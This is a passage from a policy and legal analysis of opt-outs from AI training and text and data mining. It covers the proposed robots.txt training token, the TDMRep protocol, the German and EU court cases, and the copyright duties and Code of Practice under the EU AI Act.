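On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a simpler proposal to the IETF group, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the same day that they would support it. A publisher writes an ordinary robots.txt group, but puts a policy token where the name of a crawler would normally go:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
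```

These lines refuse AI training on the whole site except the /press/ directory. The rule with the longest matching path applies, as in the rest of robots.txt, whereas TDMRep uses the first match. Sasson (2026) explains in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that a group addressed to all crawlers never matches the token. A publisher therefore has to add the new lines even if its file already blocks every crawler through such a group. The advantage of reusing the old grammar is that existing software can read it. Google's parser, for example, discards any line it does not recognise.

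*Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the companies' different timetables. Microsoft will honour the token from 1 February 2027, and Google intends to do so in early 2027. Anthropic has started work but given no date. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI promises support "in the coming months", calls the effort voluntary and keeps its existing crawler controls in force. Meta has made no commitment.

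The token's effect will also vary. At Google it will keep a site out of both training and Gemini answers that cite web pages, though Rijo reports that search rankings will not change. Microsoft is offering a separate preference for content retrieved to support an answer. The draft covers only training. Cooper regrets that it has no equivalent for search, since the two companies that run nearly all web search could have made "search yes, training no" easy to declare. Cooper also stresses that the proposal is an individual draft with no formal standing at the IETF, though support from four large companies could make it the standard in practice.

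Publishers' representatives have been less supportive. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition that works on publishing standards, called the companies' joint announcement "the antithesis" of the standards process because it came before the IETF had reviewed the draft. Springer also objects that the draft treats training as permitted unless a site refuses (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*). In the EU, this objection is really to Article 4, which already sets that default for lawful mining.

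Abu-Fadel also cites the analytics firm ScalePost, which found that only 0.15% of roughly a billion requests by the four companies' crawlers were for robots.txt. A crawler does not need to reread the file before every page, so this low share is not damning. Over 30 days and some 50 publisher properties, it works out at about 1,000 robots.txt requests per property per day.

Paul Bannister of the media company Raptive called the token "window dressing" because the companies have not promised to stop buying material from other firms' scrapers or using Common Crawl. A developer that gets a copy this way may never see the token, which stays in the publisher's robots.txt file. TDMRep metadata in a PDF or EPUB could remain in a file that is sold, but the buyer would have to check for it.

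## Court rulings, the AI Act and the Commission's list of protocols

Whether a miner breaks the law by ignoring a TDMRep signal depends first on whether the reservation is valid under Article 4(3), which the courts decide. Under the AI Act, the European Commission separately supervises how providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models handle reservations, and it has been trying to draw up a list of the protocols these providers should read.

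### Kneschke v LAION

Robert Kneschke is a German photographer who sells pictures through stock agencies. LAION, a non-profit association, built a free dataset of more than 5.85 billion image-text pairs for training image generators. According to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, LAION downloaded one of Kneschke's photos from an agency's website that prohibited automated downloading. LAION's software checked that the photo matched its caption, and the dataset then listed the photo's web address and description. Kneschke asked the Hamburg Regional Court for an injunction against LAION.

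The court dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024 because LAION could rely on the German version of the research exception in Article 3, which rightsholders cannot opt out of. It therefore did not have to decide whether the agency's terms were a valid reservation under Article 4, but the judges remarked that a reservation in natural language might be enough. They pointed to the AI Act, which calls for model providers to identify reservations with "state-of-the-art technologies", and reasoned that these include software that can understand a written sentence. They thought it would be inconsistent to let developers build such software from other people's works but not expect them to use it to read a website's terms.

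If other courts adopted that view, publishers would have less legal need for TDMRep, since a sentence in their terms of use would reserve the same right.

The Higher Regional Court in Hamburg rejected Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025, as DLA Piper's *Robert Kneschke v. LAION* (2025) reports. The court agreed that LAION could use the research exception, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*, but it took a stricter view of opt-outs. The law firm Garrigues summarises the test as whether automated systems can reliably locate, interpret and apply the reservation, given that mining is automated. The judges applied this test to the technology of 2021, when LAION made its copy. They found that Kneschke had not shown that software could then act on the agency's terms, though the same terms might pass the test for a copy made in 2026.

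The court had no TDMRep signal to rule on, and the protocol's first final report came out only in February 2022. A TDMRep signal should still meet most of the Hamburg test. Software can tell a 1 from a 0 without understanding language, and the specification defines how to handle each value. It is less certain that a crawler will find the signal. The site file has a fixed address and the header arrives with every response, but a crawler finds them only if its programmer knows about TDMRep. The ruling does not settle whether an operator has to know about every published format or only the common ones.

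Few websites would gain from a ruling that a natural-language opt-out is enough. Lawenda also searched the terms pages of a sample of sites in each of the five countries and estimated that between 0.005% and 0.092% of all reachable sites have an opt-out there. In Germany, opt-outs found only in terms pages would add about 5% to the national total, which is more than the share of German opt-outs that rely mainly on TDMRep.

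*LAION Round 2* (2025), by the digital policy think tank Open Future, counts only two earlier national rulings that dealt in substance with the form of an opt-out, and finds that they reached different conclusions. In one of them, DPG Media v Knowledge Exchange, the Amsterdam District Court held in October 2024 that reservations for online content must be machine-readable, as Mondaq's *AI and the redefinition of law in code* recounts. The court did not accept a robots.txt file that named only some AI crawlers as a reservation against a news aggregator that the file left out. TDMRep avoids this problem because its signal applies to everyone who mines the content.

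Kneschke has appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court (I ZR 281/25). *Streit um KI-Datensatz* (2026), by the news agency dpa-AFX, announced the hearing of 3 September 2026. The court had not ruled by early December. *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), from the small news site Zeitgeistish, gives 17 December as the date of the decision. The judges may not address opt-outs, because if they agree that LAION qualifies for the research exception, Kneschke loses regardless of the agency's terms. They could also refer questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has final authority on how to interpret the directive.

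### The Advocate General's opinion in Like Company v Google

The Court of Justice of the European Union has a case on generative AI before it, Like Company v Google (C-250/25), in which a Hungarian web publisher objects to the use of its articles in Google's Gemini. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. He considers that Article 4 generally permits the use of protected works to train a large language model, according to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). If he is right, an Article 4(3) reservation also covers training, and a publisher can refuse training by setting the TDMRep value to 1, even though the protocol has no separate term for it.

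Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports Szpunar's remarks on the form of a reservation, which the press release does not discuss. Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a common way to opt out and mentions Google-Extended, a name that publishers can use in the file to keep their pages out of Gemini's training. Terms of use could also be enough if current crawlers reliably understand them. Szpunar would prefer uniform standards and thinks they are on the way.

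The condition about current crawlers resembles the Hamburg test, but it could work against TDMRep. Any crawler could be programmed to read the signal, but there is little evidence that the large AI companies' crawlers do. If a court looked at what crawlers in use can read, an operator could defeat a reservation by not supporting its format. That would be hard to reconcile with Article 4(3), which gives the choice to the rightsholder. A test based on what an operator could reasonably have programmed its crawler to read would avoid this problem and suit TDMRep better.

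The opinion does not bind the Court, and the judgment might not address reservations. Szpunar advises the judges to declare the questions about training inadmissible, because there is no evidence that Google trained its models on Like Company's articles and because training is not an "online use" of a press publication. Szpunar (2026) warns in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that some of the opinion's views on these hypothetical questions are provisional.

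### What the AI Act requires

Since 2 August 2025, Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models, including open-source ones, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting reservations under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive. Under recital 106, this duty applies wherever the model was trained, so a company that trains in the United States and sells in the EU cannot avoid it by relying on American law. A recital guides interpretation but does not create obligations by itself, and providers may still contest this one.

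The duty supplements copyright law. If a provider ignores a publisher's reservation, the publisher still has to sue for infringement in a national court, because the Act gives publishers no right to compensation. The Commission enforces Article 53, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine GPAI providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

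Publishers also need to find out whether a provider has respected their reservations. Cornelißen reports that Szpunar refers them to the Act's separate requirement that providers publish a summary of their training data. The Commission's template for the summary asks most providers to list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by amount of content. A large journal publisher might find its own domain there, but it would not learn which articles the provider used or whether they came from pages marked 0 or 1.

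Article 53 does not name any protocol. A provider could not read every possible opt-out on the web, and the Commission could not easily fine a company for missing an obscure one, so both have an interest in a limited list of signals to check. The Code of Practice was the first attempt at such a list.

### Measure 1.3 of the Code of Practice

The July 2025 Code of Practice is a voluntary document that GPAI providers can sign to show how they meet their duties under the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it that summer. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which does not cover copyright.

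Under Measure 1.3 of the copyright chapter, signatories that crawl the web, or have it crawled for them, commit to following robots.txt as standardised in the IETF's RFC 9309. They also commit to following later versions that the IETF shows to be workable for AI companies and rightsholders. If the IETF adopted the training token of October 2026 as part of robots.txt, signatories might therefore have to follow it under the Code as well as under their own promises.

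They also commit to respect other machine-readable protocols, and the Code gives location-based and asset-based metadata as examples. A protocol can qualify if an international or European standardisation organisation has adopted it. It can also qualify if it is state of the art, technically implementable and widely adopted by rightsholders, taking different cultural sectors into account, and if rightsholders, AI providers and others have generally agreed on it in discussions at EU level.

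TDMRep cannot qualify in the first way because it is a Community Group report that no standards body has adopted. Promotion to a W3C Recommendation might not change that, because the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation recognises only ISO, the International Electrotechnical Commission and the International Telecommunication Union as international bodies. If the Code's phrase covers only those three, the ISO route that the TDMRep group discussed in April 2025 would be safer than the W3C one.

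That leaves agreement at EU level. The "widely adopted" requirement would be hard for TDMRep to meet across the whole web, where Lawenda found the file on about one site in 5,000. The reference to different cultural sectors helps, because TDMRep could be judged by its use in scholarly and book publishing, where it has most of its adopters. It would do poorly if judged by its use among photographers or musicians.

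Measure 1.3 also leaves rightsholders free to reserve their rights in any other appropriate manner. A publisher's TDMRep signal can therefore be a valid reservation under Article 4(3) even if the Commission never adds the protocol to its list. A signatory that ignored the signal might keep its commitments under Measure 1.3 and still infringe copyright. The signatory would probably argue that it followed the procedure the Commission endorsed. But the Code cannot change the directive, and a national court would have to decide whether the reservation was machine-readable.

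Another gap is that the measure covers only crawling. If a company buys a collection of journal articles from a firm that gathered them for its own purposes, the buyer has not obviously had them crawled "on its behalf", so the measure may not apply. Article 53 itself has no such limit, however, and the reservation may still be inside the PDFs.

### The Commission's unfinished list

From December 2025 to January 2026, the Commission consulted on protocols for reserving rights from text and data mining. It wanted to draw up a list of generally agreed protocols that providers would have to follow, according to the second part of Open Future's analysis, Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*. The Commission considered seven solutions. It held a workshop on 2 June 2026 and issued a summary report, but it delayed the second workshop and had published no list by October 2026.

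By then, the AI Act's duty had applied for 14 months. Meanwhile, a signatory can meet its commitments under Measure 1.3 without ever requesting a tdmrep.json file. Agreement at EU level has so far been no quicker than the IETF, although the Code presents it as a quicker solution while formal standards are in progress.

A place on the list would matter more for TDMRep than for the signals that already use robots.txt. The four companies behind the training token have said they will support it, and signatories have to follow ordinary robots.txt rules anyway. No large AI developer has made a comparable commitment to TDMRep, so a listing would give such developers their first strong reason to implement it.

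### CCIA's objections

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, opposes listing TDMRep. Each additional protocol would require engineering work from these companies and probably reduce the data they can use for training. CCIA calls TDMRep redundant, unstandardised and unworkable. It also objects that metadata gets stripped from files and cannot prove who owns a work.

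It is fair to call TDMRep's site file, tdmrep.json, redundant. Like robots.txt, it sits on the publisher's server and applies rules to paths. Once the training token takes effect, a publisher will be able to refuse training in robots.txt without listing every crawler. Most of the news sites with a TDMRep file already block AI crawlers in robots.txt too. But robots.txt can't replace the TDMRep metadata in an EPUB or PDF, which stays in the file when a bookseller hosts a copy.

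CCIA is right that TDMRep is not a formal standard, but this is a weak argument against listing it, because the Code's second route exists for protocols that no standards body has adopted.

Whether TDMRep is workable depends on which part of it a crawler has to read. The JSON file takes only one extra request per site, and the crawler receives the headers and HTML anyway. EPUBs and PDFs take more work because the crawler has to open each file. The PDF rules also have gaps, and the matching rule for the site file is ambiguous. A fourth version could correct these faults in a few paragraphs, but a company that had to comply with the 2024 text could reasonably ask which reading the Commission would enforce.

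If the Commission listed only the site file and the header, it would choose the parts that are easiest to implement but most similar to robots.txt. The metadata in EPUBs and PDFs offers the most beyond robots.txt, but CCIA's practical complaints are strongest there.

People and programs strip metadata, for example when they convert a PDF to plain text. TDMRep has no protection against this, so some reservations will get lost, and publishers have reason to use several techniques. This loss does not justify a provider ignoring the reservations that remain. EU copyright law also prohibits knowingly removing rights-management information to enable infringement, and such information arguably includes a link to licensing terms.

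The protocol's text supports CCIA on ownership. A TDM policy can name the rightsholder and give an address, but nobody checks either, and anyone who can edit a file can write a 1 into it. But robots.txt does not prove ownership either, and signatories have already agreed to follow it. Lawenda notes that site owners are often not the rightsholders of what they publish, and platforms write many of the opt-outs in robots.txt for their customers. A false 0 is riskier than a false 1, which keeps a developer from mining some text it could have used. A website that posts a book without permission cannot waive the author's rights, so a crawler that follows the site's 0 could copy the book unlawfully. An operator can reduce that risk by treating a 1 as binding and a 0 from an unfamiliar site with caution.

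### The publishers' case

Publishers' bodies such as STM, the scientific publishers' association, want TDMRep on the Commission's list. Their members have already paid to install it and stand to earn licence fees if AI developers respect it. These bodies argue that the signal is easy to find, works for whole sites as well as single files, and directs miners to a licence.

The first claim is true of the site file, which always has the same address, but less true of the protocol as a whole, because the value that applies may be inside the downloaded document. Publishers could make the signal easier to find by always using the site file alongside any other technique, but the specification does not require this.

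TDMRep works at both levels for journals and ebooks, which are STM's main concern. It has no agreed way to embed an opt-out in an image, audio or video file. Photographers would need another protocol, and Wolters Kluwer's article mentions two that also offer opt-outs. C2PA records the origin of media files, and IPTC PLUS is a set of metadata fields for photographs. A list that served every cultural sector would probably have to include several protocols, and the crawler operators in CCIA would have to support them all.

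The claim about licensing is the most favourable to the protocol. A TDM policy is optional and gives a miner little more than a contact address, although robots.txt alone does not provide one. But a provider can respect a reservation by leaving the work out, so the licence link has little bearing on whether the Commission should require crawlers to read the signal.

### Whether a shared vocabulary should come first

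Open Future wants the parties to agree on a common vocabulary before anyone relies on a collection of protocols. Its Wolters Kluwer article argues from the Hamburg ruling that if software has to act on a reservation automatically, it must be able to interpret the reservation, and the meaning must be the same in every protocol. LAION made a similar argument in its written submission when Kneschke appealed, though as the defendant it had an obvious interest in a demanding test. Open Future, by contrast, defends the open web and fears that competing signals will help intermediaries make paid crawling normal. The article's author also co-edits the IETF's draft vocabulary and so has a stake in its success.

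This criticism applies less to TDMRep than to most of its rivals, because TDMRep takes its one category from the directive. A GPAI provider that finds a TDMRep value of 1 knows that the publisher has reserved all mining under Article 4. If training is a form of mining, as Szpunar and the national courts have assumed, the provider may not rely on that article's exception to train on the work.

Common definitions matter more when a site uses more than one system. The December 2025 version of Really Simple Licensing (RSL) has a broad category for all automated processing, with narrower ones for AI use, training and search beneath it. The broad category works much like the directive's definition of mining, according to the Wolters Kluwer article, so software could treat it as roughly equivalent to a TDMRep reservation. The narrower terms have no counterpart in TDMRep. A newspaper might permit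 training in robots.txt and publish a TDMRep value of 1 to refuse other kinds of mining. The TDMRep specification ranks only its own signals, so a crawler that reads both has no rule for deciding whether the newspaper has allowed training.

A shared vocabulary would let the newspaper express that choice, but the Commission could also settle the conflict with a simpler rule, such as following the more restrictive signal. That rule would sometimes block training that a publisher would allow, but the publisher could correct this by changing its signals. Waiting for the IETF would also disadvantage publishers, mainly those whose only reservation is inside an ebook or PDF, because the drafts that build on robots.txt do not reach those files.
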